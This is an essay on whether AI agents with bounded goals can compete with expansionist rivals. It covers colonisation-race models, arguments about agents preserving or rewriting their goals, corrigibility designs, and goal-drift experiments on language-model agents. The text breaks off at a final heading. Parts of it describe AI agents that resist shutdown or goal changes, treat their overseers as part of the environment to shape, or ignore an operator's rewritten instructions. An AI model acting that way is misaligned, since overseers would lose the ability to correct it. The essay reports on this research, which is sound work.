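In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly the maximum speed and start spending resources on welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies available.

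Both civilisations would send out probes that land, build more probes and send those onwards. Each probe needs an AI to guide it and a vast amount of technical and astronomical information. Instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that information, and storing it all might take up only a tiny part of the probe's mass, most of which is propulsion, fuel and machinery. Shulman therefore suggested that the Eudaimonians might lose only about a trillionth of their speed. Over 10 billion light-years, they would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and, at close to the speed of light, arrive about four days late. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

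A speed difference of one part in a trillion is too small to matter, because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach. The difference would be decisive only over a much longer distance. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians' goal to survive the journey. Living things make errors when they reproduce, and selection acts on the results. Computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct the differences, so a lasting change in a probe's goal is far less likely than a mutation in an animal.

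The estimated speed penalty matters most here. If caring about welfare slowed the probes by one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind after the same journey, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. If it slowed them by 1%, they would be 100 million light-years behind, and the Locusts would have reached a great many galaxies first.

### What a bounded agent would gain

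The Eudaimonians have an open-ended goal. Each extra star lets them support more people, so they have a reason to take every star they can reach. Shulman's argument applies to a bounded agent only if expansion protects what the agent wants. For example, an agent that wants to keep one archive readable for fifty years gains nothing from a second galaxy or a tenth data centre unless it makes the archive safer.

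Whether a bounded agent expands depends on how hard it is to defend a small holding against a large rival. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) assumes that even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders using far fewer resources than the invasion would take. In that case, a bounded agent can develop one site and stop.

Suppose instead that a defender can hold out only against attackers with up to 100 times its resources. If a rival of the same size starts doubling every month, the bounded agent is safe for between six and seven months. After that it must also double every month to keep its holdings from falling below a hundredth of the rival's. It then grows as fast as the rival, though its goal is still modest. It may have to start earlier, because there may be no resources left to claim by the time it needs them.

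Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes meeting many people who are confident that war in space would favour the defender. Carlsmith is less sure, and worries about arms races against rivals that like building weapons for their own sake. A bounded agent that expands could also provoke rivals that would otherwise have left it alone.

### Selection at the frontier

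Hanson (1998) had reached a bleaker conclusion than Shulman did fourteen years later. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models a wave of colonists moving between "oases" such as stars. It assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis before somebody settles it. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge eventually travel at the highest sustainable average speed, whatever the first colonists wanted.

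Suppose the next oasis is 10 light-years away and a seed (Hanson's word for a colonising probe) takes 20 years to get there. A colony that grows for 30 years before launching can build enough seeds for four to survive the trip, so its lineage multiplies and advances 10 light-years every 50 years. A colony that launches after 20 years can build fewer seeds, and only one survives, so its lineage doesn't multiply but advances 10 light-years every 40 years. After 2,000 years, this faster lineage is 500 light-years out, while the more prolific one has covered 400.

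In general, frontier colonists maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1, where x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T is the time between them, and G is the expected number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. A colony that used resources for anything else would take longer to produce its one surviving seed, and its lineage would fall behind.

Yet Hanson's 2008 chapter also allows for patient agents. Colonists can leave a few settlers behind at an oasis without losing much speed, so selection against leaving them is weak. Since early settlers can hold an oasis indefinitely, a region's population long after the wave has passed depends on who was in the wave and how often they left settlers. Suppose Eudaimonians make up half of the frontier and leave settlers at 90% of their oases, while Locusts make up the other half and leave them at 10%. The Eudaimonians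 then hold nine-tenths of the settled oases. These may be poor places to live, though, because Hanson also assumes that colonists use up resources launching their seeds.

Hanson agreed with Shulman that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could keep a large share of whatever the race had not burned, if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used only oases that had fallen too far behind to affect the race. But he added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

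I think Shulman has the better of this exchange as far as patience goes.

Software can wait for as long as it is programmed to. Variety among the probes is a harder problem, because selection in Hanson's model requires colonists with different values. Shulman's error correction stops new values from arising by accident, but it doesn't remove the differences in a first wave that already contains many kinds of probe.

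Coordination within a region might not remove the pressure either. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that coordination would limit the pressure to the borders between regions and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but added that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

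### Goals that survive without being acted on

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less confident than Shulman that goals would stay fixed. He accepts that advanced life forms could make copying errors negligible. But they would also learn, acquire new abilities and combine parts of different minds, and any of these could produce tendencies that nobody foresaw. If some members of the original population already cared only about their own spread, they would increase without any mutation.

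Bostrom contrasts such fitness-maximisers with "eudaemonic" agents, which keep interests like art, play and friendship. In one scenario, digital minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. A mind that insisted on doing its own arithmetic, like a hobbyist who grows vegetables, would lose out to more efficient minds.

Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition in two senses. Their rivals might take their resources until they died out, or the eudaemonic agents might keep everything they had while their rivals grew. In the second case, if the two kinds start equal and the rivals grow tenfold, the eudaemonic share falls from a half to an eleventh. The eudaemonic agents persist, but nothing helps them recover if they decline, so this is not stable coexistence.

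Bostrom also mentions in passing that some eudaemonic agents might survive by permanently suppressing their inclinations. They might start before a rival arrives, because they expect to lose otherwise. Shulman's Eudaimonians use the same strategy, but they can stop racing once the last galaxies are taken. If competition never lets up, the agents keep their goal but never get to act on it, and the welfare they postponed never comes.

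Bostrom does not treat this outcome as certain. When two kinds need the same resources, ecology gives some reason to expect the less efficient one to die out. But unlike plants and animals, these agents could form alliances, perhaps with permanent and verifiable commitments. Some eudaemonic agents might then gain lasting protection within the winning coalition.

### When the goal forbids the means

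*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) sets out the general thesis that some values lead to more expansion than others and so, other things being equal, should be more common among the civilisations and AIs that control the most. It also sets out a reply, which Buhler calls the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", that agents with other values can colonise first and act on those values later, so selection has little effect on which values become common.

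Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the selection would be. Selection would be weaker if civilisations fixed their values early, because it could then act only between civilisations. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if even slightly expansionist civilisations could travel at close to the speed of light, the most expansionist ones could hardly go faster.

The strength of selection also depends on which values are competing. The Eudaimonians can put off creating happy lives until the race is over, but an agent that objects to something in the race itself cannot put off its concern in the same way. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, compares "positive utilitarians", who value things like pleasure and disvalue nothing, with agents who also want to prevent suffering. If unrestrained expansion causes x units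 of suffering for every 10 units of value, the second group faces a "disvalue penalty" of x/10. The positive utilitarians' penalty is zero because they do not count the suffering.

Counting suffering as a penalty changes what an agent does only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that the fastest expansion would create 10 units of value, while a careful one that caused no suffering would create only 6, because rivals would take the rest. An agent that subtracts x units for the suffering caused by the fast route will choose the careful route only when x is above 4. If x is 2, the fast route is still worth 8, so the agent takes it and behaves exactly like a positive utilitarian. An agent that refuses to cause any suffering always takes the careful route and always loses ground to rivals.

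Buhler gives several reasons why concern for suffering is hard to postpone. Agents have to think about how to avoid a destructive conflict before they meet the other side. The programs that help with colonisation might suffer. A small corruption of humane values could produce something terrible by the standards of those values, so agents that hold them have more reason to spend time on safeguards. These agents could join the faster group and argue for caution from within, but Buhler expects that most would be pushed out or change their values, and that those who remained would not argue very hard. Buhler is deeply uncertain about how much this matters compared with other forces.

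The same distinction applies to bounded AI agents. An agent whose goal limits only what it wants to achieve is still free to expand as a means. But if the archive agent's goal is to keep the archive readable without ever using more than two servers, buying a data centre defeats the goal, so the agent cannot borrow that strategy. A limit on means therefore puts an agent at a disadvantage against any rival without the limit.

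### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar question about people competing with AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win the group a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what people want, and influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it. The name comes from game theory, and "stealing" here means using a strategy that was also open to the AI.

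In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then the AI has no edge over any one group. All 100 competitors should finish with equal shares, so humans should keep 99%. This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, holds better for majorities than for minorities, because some strategies depend on finding others who share one's values. A few bounded agents among many expansionists could not copy those strategies.

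Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers the first, the difficulty of alignment, the most important. If people cannot build capable AIs that serve their goals, they cannot copy any strategy that relies on having them. Several of the others concern agents that could copy a strategy but would find it unacceptable:

- An agent that does not care whether the world survives can take productive risks that more cautious agents cannot.
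- A 1% minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of it, and the other 99% have no way to copy that threat.
- An AI that serves people has to keep them alive and free from manipulation, while a rival that only wants to make paperclips can threaten them with a plague.

Another failure on the list, similar to the problem of bounded goals, is that people want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose an AI has 1% of all resources and devotes all of it to the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might win back by taxing savers.

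The AI's advantage is one-time if people set aside a tenth of their resources and leave it to grow. But if everyone earns 5% a year, and the AI reinvests all its earnings while people reinvest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest, the AI's share keeps rising and passes one half after about 105 years. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai warned that the advantage may not be one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time. An example would be someone who every year intends to start saving the next year.

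Christiano hoped to build AIs that serve their users' short-term preferences and are corrigible, meaning roughly that they stay under human control and accept correction. Dai's main objection was that deferring to users in this way conflicts with long-term success. Users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and a deferential AI has to respect those mistakes while its unaligned rivals exploit them. Users may also never ask for a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

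Christiano replied that the short-term preferences were broad, such as wanting to gain flexible influence and keep control of it. He said the AI would not need to watch and imitate its rival, because it could find good strategies by the same methods as its rival. Dai suspected that the proposal looked safe only under a narrow meaning of "preferences" and competitive only under a broad one. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only steps in training a more capable system, and that by "preferences" he meant what users would want on reflection.

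This reply partly answers the objection, but it assumes the AI has a lot of discretion. An AI with a general instruction to gather influence for its user can expand as soon as that becomes useful. An AI that needs its user to approve each step, including steps the user may not understand, can switch strategy only with permission, so it competes as a slow switcher at best.

Christiano himself thinks the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. A large majority can also stop a minority from doing harm, which doesn't depend on copying anyone.

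### Rivals with no use for what they save

Carlsmith uses Locusts to show how the assumption could fail even for agents that are free to copy anything. A utilitarian and an AI that wants to make paperclips can compete in the same way until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. Both need resources then, so both would gain from an agreement not to waste them while competing. Locusts have no use for leftover resources, so they would gain nothing from such an agreement.

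In a small model of this effect, two civilisations each hold 1 unit of resources and compete for new territory worth 2 units, which they divide in proportion to what each burns in the race. If both want resources for later, each does best to burn half a unit and finishes with 1.5, whereas an agreement not to race would leave each with 2. Locusts burn their whole unit. The Eudaimonians could copy them and take half the territory, but would finish with only 1 unit. They do better to burn about 0.41, which gives them 29% of the territory and leaves them with 1.17 units in all.

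How much this matters depends on how much territory the extra burning gains. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and makes it less than 1% faster. That favours Shulman's view. But a civilisation could use the energy for more probes or for weapons, and nobody has shown convincingly how much it would gain from that.

If burning more resources gains little and the goal rules out none of the means of expansion, Eudaimonians and Locusts send out much the same probes at much the same speed. An observer at the frontier could not tell them apart, even though their goals differ. Each lineage roughly keeps its initial share of the frontier, but neither tends to recover after a setback. The difference would be easier to see in colonies that have fallen too far behind to affect the race, where Eudaimonians can start building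 homes but Locusts have no reason to do anything except try to catch up.

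## When an agent would rewrite the goal itself

An agent that expands to protect a modest goal still has that goal and can go back to acting modestly when competition eases. Replacing the goal is a deeper change. If bounded agents did this, they might leave many descendants, none of them bounded. Most writers on the subject expect agents to avoid replacing their goals.

### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

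An agent considering a new goal must judge it by its current goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will therefore protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score possible outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it had cared about.

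Suppose the archive agent has a 95% chance of keeping its archive readable for fifty years. If it adopted the goal of owning as many data centres as possible, it might later wipe the archive to free up space, and the chance would fall to 40%. The agent compares the two chances and keeps its current goal. The extra data centres don't count in the comparison, because the agent doesn't yet want them for their own sake.

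Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to install a utility function that gives every outcome the top score.

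To put numbers on this, suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries and 5% when it doesn't care. A win scores 1, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a win in every game would be worth 10 in total. Three kinds of agent value the two options as follows:

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
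| Ignorant: by its present goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic: by its present goal, foreseeing how its behaviour will change | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, while the ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting and may do it by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent starting with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. By their account, an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids rewriting, whereas their proof covers every optimal policy.

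A realistic agent also resists changes by its designers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers that such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. It argues that rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, so an agent that drops a goal and then fails to achieve it has not failed at any goal of its own. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic answered with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall painted and knows that it now won't be, so she is neglecting a necessary means to a goal she has at that moment.

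The critic's reply is convincing for agents that score whole futures by their present goal, as the realistic agent does. Southan answered that the paper does not predict what AIs will do and only denies that abandoning a goal is irrational. The exchange shows that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on its design. An agent that looks only one step ahead lacks this kind of reason to keep its goal.

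### Satisficers that become maximisers

A satisficer is content once its expected result passes a threshold, which makes it look like a natural design for a bounded agent. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. The argument is based on an inequality:

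E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

U is the quantity the agent cares about, such as the number of paperclips, and E(U) is its expected value. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest E(U), while a satisficer accepts any option whose E(U) reaches a threshold, so it may take a lower one. A satisficer therefore cannot reduce E(U) by rewriting itself as a maximiser, unless other agents penalise maximisers. If its own plan for reaching the threshold is complicated, it may be simpler for the satisficer to rewrite itself and leave the planning to the maximiser.

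The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is good enough for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would prefer it. If the satisficer expects to pass the threshold anyway, it has no reason to change. But a commenter called BruceyB described a case in which it does. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can turn down to get 10 instead.

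As a satisficer, Sally will accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss she can therefore expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below the target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So Sally meets her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter replied that a satisficer that planned its whole strategy in advance would decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting its goal. Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. It would still differ from a maximiser when several strategies meet the target, because it could choose among them on other grounds. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could accept the 9.

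The result changes if the limit is part of the utility function. Suppose paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally. Her expected score is then 8.5 whether she takes 9 or 10, so she gains nothing by changing her goal. If extra paperclips lowered her score, the change would leave her worse off. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser. Its goal is stable, but it may still behave immodestly, for instance by endlessly recounting its paperclips to be more certain it has nine. Similarly, the archive agent might buy data centres to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

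A threshold on the expected result avoids that problem, but it lets the agent accept gambles that will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips can accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹, because the expected value is 10. An agent with the capped function would prefer nine paperclips for certain.

Commenters also noted that a satisficer could leave its own goal alone and build a maximiser to do the work, and that the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer's goal was met. For a lineage, this has much the same effect as rewriting the goal, because the offspring's goal is unbounded even though the parent's is still bounded.

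Armstrong later looked for agents that would not take this route. *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, from 2017, describes an agent that wants its expected score to fall within a range, for example between 4 and 6. Three actions score 0, 5 and 10, one is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. If it always took the higher score, it would average 8.3, which is above its range. It can average exactly 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, a circle of preferences that no maximiser could have. A satisficer can always accept becoming a maximiser, because a higher expected score never takes it below its threshold, but becoming a maximiser can take this agent above its range.

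Armstrong admits that the design has a loophole. An agent that wants to expect about five data centres could toss a coin and seize ten if it came up heads. Armstrong also calls the agent highly unstable and expects it to modify itself quickly into something else. A lineage of such agents might avoid becoming maximisers but still not stay bounded in any useful sense.

Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) sets different requirements. The satisficer should not effectively help an agent that maximises the satisficer's goal, or effectively resist one that minimises it. The first requirement would stop the satisficer from building a maximiser as its servant. The second would severely handicap it among rivals, because bounded agents in the patch model survive by winning contests for sites, and an archive agent that put up little resistance to a destroyer of archives would win few of them.

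### When rivals react to the goal

The theorem on realistic agents assumes that an agent's next observation does not depend on whether it has rewritten itself. Everitt and colleagues describe this assumption as mainly technical, which is true for an agent alone with a chessboard. But the assumption fails when the agent has rivals who can tell what it wants and treat it accordingly.

Omohundro had already listed this among the exceptions to goal preservation, crediting it to Shulman. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goal, even though revenge uses up resources, and show others the change to deter attacks. His other exceptions are goals that refer to the agent's own utility function, and goals that take up so much storage that deleting part of them is worthwhile. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds changes made under duress. A system that had become very poor might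 accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, developed the exception for watchful rivals into a general account. They call the standard view the Omohundro–Bostrom theory and give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would rewrite its goal. The agent must expect that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. The first condition makes the agent willing to change, but it will usually hold only if the other two do.

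The first condition can hold when others can see the agent's goal itself, because keeping the old goal and merely acting as if it had the new one would then fail. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain with a brain scanner and a gun who will shoot anyone whose goal has not changed. When others can't see the goal, pretending is better than changing, so agents have to produce evidence that is hard to fake.

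In one of their examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly cannot bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80. Acquiring this aversion therefore serves the agent's original goal of having more money. But if both agents acquire it, both get nothing.

These changes do not always make an agent more aggressive. The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The maximiser gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if it were off. Whether rewriting makes bounded agents expansionist or the reverse therefore depends on which goals the other agents reward and whether those agents are strong enough for their reactions to matter. By the same reasoning, an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason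 to rewrite its goal.

An agent can also approve a series of changes that leaves it with a goal it would never have accepted directly. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, both adopting a goal that gives half its weight to each product. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they switch to a goal of loving thumbtacks and hating paperclips. Suppose war would leave the allies with 10 units of each product, while agreement would produce 30 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their current goal, agreement is worth 15 and war 10, so they accept, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips.

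It could have prevented this by adding a clause to its first new goal that ruled out any later change that would work against its original goal. Such clauses can affect how much partners trust the agent. A thumbtack maximiser gains little from an ally whose desire for thumbtacks can easily be erased, and it may also suspect that the ally contains a hidden program that will restore its old goal later.

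### How competition could wear a goal away

Miller and colleagues then ask what happens when the pressure never lets up. They define a hyper-competitive environment by four features:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- Every AI has access to the same technology.
- The AIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

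In the example, each AI plays a game every day with another AI chosen at random, and both can gain by cooperating. They can rely on each other only if their goals visibly commit them to cooperating. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing others in this way, and 1 − p the share left for everything else it cares about. A higher p brings the AI more resources.

If every AI has a p of 0.5, one that moves to 0.51 outcompetes its neighbours, which will die unless they follow. The same thing can happen again at 0.51, so p tends to one. Each step can make sense under an AI's current goal, because it will produce more paperclips by surviving with 49% of its weight on them than by dying with 50%. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining weight on paperclips, that weight would fall from 50% to less than 0.5% after 44 rounds. Miller and colleagues compare this to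 perfect competition, which drives firms' profits to zero.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a p of 0.9 were enough to convince everyone, raising it further would gain nothing, and a tenth of the original goal would survive. The second feature is also harsher than anything in the patch model, where a weaker competitor can live on vacant sites. An AI can keep more of its goal where competitors similarly leave some resources unused. Bounded goals may have an advantage because they can take few resources to meet. An AI with 1% of its weight on the archive could still keep the archive readable if competition left it two servers to spare.

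Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on one goal is only a possibility. The AIs might agree on a maximum for p, as people might agree to limit an arms race. Rewriting a goal benefits an AI only if others can observe the goal, so cheating on the agreement would be easier to detect, but an AI might still reveal a forbidden change to one neighbour and hide it from the rest. Convergence could also make cooperation easier, which would end the hyper-competition that caused it. This would work only if the AIs came to share an aim such as making paperclips, because AIs that each want their own survival would remain rivals.

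Different goals may also work best in different places, such as near a black hole or in the empty space between galaxies. Miller and colleagues add that a single larger goal could specify what to want in each place, though an AI might not carry all of it because of the memory required. This would resemble plasticity, with one inherited rule producing different goals in different conditions.

### Two niches without two lineages

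An agent's best goal may also depend on which goals the other agents have. Miller and colleagues imagine two goals, "Aggressive" and "Passive", that fare against each other much as Hawks and Doves do, so the population settles at a mixture of the two.

In the $100 negotiation, suppose ordinary agents split the money evenly with each other and accept $20 from an agent that demands $80, while two demanders get nothing from each other. If a share q of agents are demanders, a demander averages 80(1 − q) dollars and an ordinary agent 50(1 − q) + 20q. Both average $32 when q is 0.6. When demanders are rare, they get $80 while ordinary agents get about $50. When ordinary agents are rare, they get $20 while demanders get almost nothing. Each goal therefore becomes more common when it is rare, which is the condition for stable coexistence.

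This restores two niches, but if agents can rewrite their goals, no lineage is tied to either niche. Suppose lineage A consists of 60 demanders and lineage B of 40 ordinary agents, and an accident destroys half of A. Demanders are now 30 of the remaining 70 agents, fewer than the 42 that would balance the population. A demander therefore averages about $46, while an ordinary agent averages $37. Twelve members of B can gain by becoming demanders. Once they do, the population is again 60% demanders and 40% ordinary agents, and everyone averages $32. But lineage A still has only 43% of the population and nothing helps it recover, so the lineages do not coexist stably even though the goals do.

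This works smoothly only if agents can rewrite their goals in both directions, and they may be unwilling to change back. An ordinary agent that wants money has a reason to become a demander. Once it has, it judges changing back by its new goal, which treats accepting less than $80 as a disaster. If 80 agents out of 100 became demanders at once, they would average $16 and the ordinary agents $26, yet none of the demanders would want to change back. Their share would fall only if poorer agents died or left fewer copies. Agents could avoid this by adding a clause that later changes be judged by the original goal, but opponents would then know that the demand might be negotiable.

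### Choosing a goal and surviving with one

The account of hyper-competition conflates two processes that can produce the same result. Miller and colleagues write that AIs will sacrifice most of their goals to survive, and also that any AI that fails to do so will soon die. In the first process, an agent adopts a new goal because doing so serves its current one. In the second, agents start with different goals and some leave more copies than others, which can happen even if no agent is able to change its goal.

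Selection can therefore displace bounded goals even if every agent preserves its goal perfectly. Bostrom's fitness-maximisers, for example, would increase without any mutation. Goal preservation helps them, because copies that keep their parent's goal also pass on whatever advantage it brings.

Selection, however, can act only where agents differ, as they do in Hanson's model of the frontier, while a rewrite could convert a whole population of identical agents in a day. But an agent will refuse a rewrite that its present goal condemns, even if the change would make it more competitive, and selection has no such limit. The proof that realistic agents preserve their goals therefore rules out some rewrites, but it doesn't show that those agents will avoid being outnumbered.

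Differences in goals could come from training. In early 2026, AI safety researchers were still debating how an AI might acquire an open-ended goal. Developers might train it on tasks with no natural end, or reward it for a running total without penalizing it for taking longer. Training on limited tasks could also produce a system with a wider aim that happened to do well on them. Some consider that very unlikely, because the wider aim would have to outperform simpler habits and survive penalties for wasted effort. Others think capable minds almost always find something to care about in new situations. More simply, people might ask an AI to make the world better without saying when to stop.

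There is also debate about whether an agent that expands as a means to a goal could come to treat expansion as a goal in itself. One argument against this is that an agent has no reason to keep gathering resources once it has finished the task it needed them for. The reply is that many tasks, such as being helpful, are never definitely finished. The argument is therefore stronger for the archive agent, whose task ends after fifty years, than for an assistant whose task has no end date.

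Designers can also change a goal from outside, and newer formal work covers how to stop agents from resisting the change. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) observes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, and constructs a version of the goal without that reason. In a simple example, an agent walks to a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. Walking straight there is worth 10 to the agent if it refuses any request and 6 if it accepts requests, while a detour to disable the requests is worth 9.

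Hudson's method scores each route as if the agent had refused shutdown, then adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, walking straight and accepting scores 10.1, walking straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1, so the agent walks straight and accepts shutdown. It also receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by rewriting its goal afterwards. Whoever controls the update channel can still change the goal, and could make a bounded lineage expansionist or the reverse.

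A lineage can drift even if nobody changes its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides what a self-modifying agent can change into five parts: what it can represent, how it learns, which edits it accepts, its memory, and the interface that supplies its reward or utility. Changes that improve performance now can leave the agent less able to learn from later correction. To save computing time, the archive agent might stop learning which file formats people can open, and go on guarding files that nobody can read.

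## What present AI systems can change about themselves

Experiments can partly answer how easily AI agents switch strategies and whether they ever rewrite their goals, and researchers have run experiments on both questions since 2025. Most present agents combine a language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and carries out the actions its text specifies. Changing any of these parts can change what the agent does.

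| Kind of change | Who makes it | Time until it takes effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | The operator | The agent's next step, if the agent takes it up at all | Writing a few sentences |
| Shift of strategy within a task | The agent | One step | Little directly, but the agent may fail to undo the old strategy |
| Edit to a memory or purpose file | The agent, its user or another program | The next time the agent reads the file | Small to make, harder to undo |
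| Edit to the agent's own code | The agent | Within a task, or several hours per version | Hundreds of dollars per version in one experiment |
| Retraining | Usually the developer | No figure for a change of goal | No figure for a change of goal |

Only retraining alters the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

### Taking up a new goal and going back to an old one

Operators usually state an agent's goal in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the rest of the model's input. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents keep to such a goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that supported the other goal, but no order to switch.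 The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests according to its goal. An agent that invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

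Another of their experiments comes closer to the case of a bounded agent that expands as a means to its goal. The agents had the goal of minimising emissions, but their instructions told them to maximise profits first and return to the original goal once the fund had met a target. Much like the test of commitment suggested by the salamander experiment, this gave the agents a reason to expand and then removed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying stocks that fit the original goal in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit in some of them. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from it after 16 rounds.

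Models were generally worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones. If an agent with this habit returned to restraint, it would stop expanding but keep what it had taken, so the change would free no sites for its rivals.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Agents may therefore drift because they imitate their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent that keeps seeking profit is repeating what it did before and has not adopted profit as a final goal.

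Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models hardly drifted from their stated goal in 30 rounds of pressure. But several drifted when they took over a run from a weaker model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in their predecessor's direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal. An agent can thus inherit a strategy from a record of another agent's actions, even if the two share no weights. Most models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put patients in order.

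Menon and colleagues tested how agents respond when an operator changes their goal. After 15 rounds of maximising profits, the system prompt was rewritten to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch in the next ten rounds, although Claude usually switched when it could reason at length before acting. Agents almost always pursued one goal or the other completely, so models that respond to a new instruction do so very quickly, and the main uncertainty is whether a given model will respond.

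Agents also abandon some instructions more readily than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents a constraint to respect while they worked, and found that how often they broke it depended strongly on the constraint. It names three likely factors: how well the constraint fits the model's values, how much pressure there is to break it, and how much earlier work the agent has in its context.

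### Purpose files and memories

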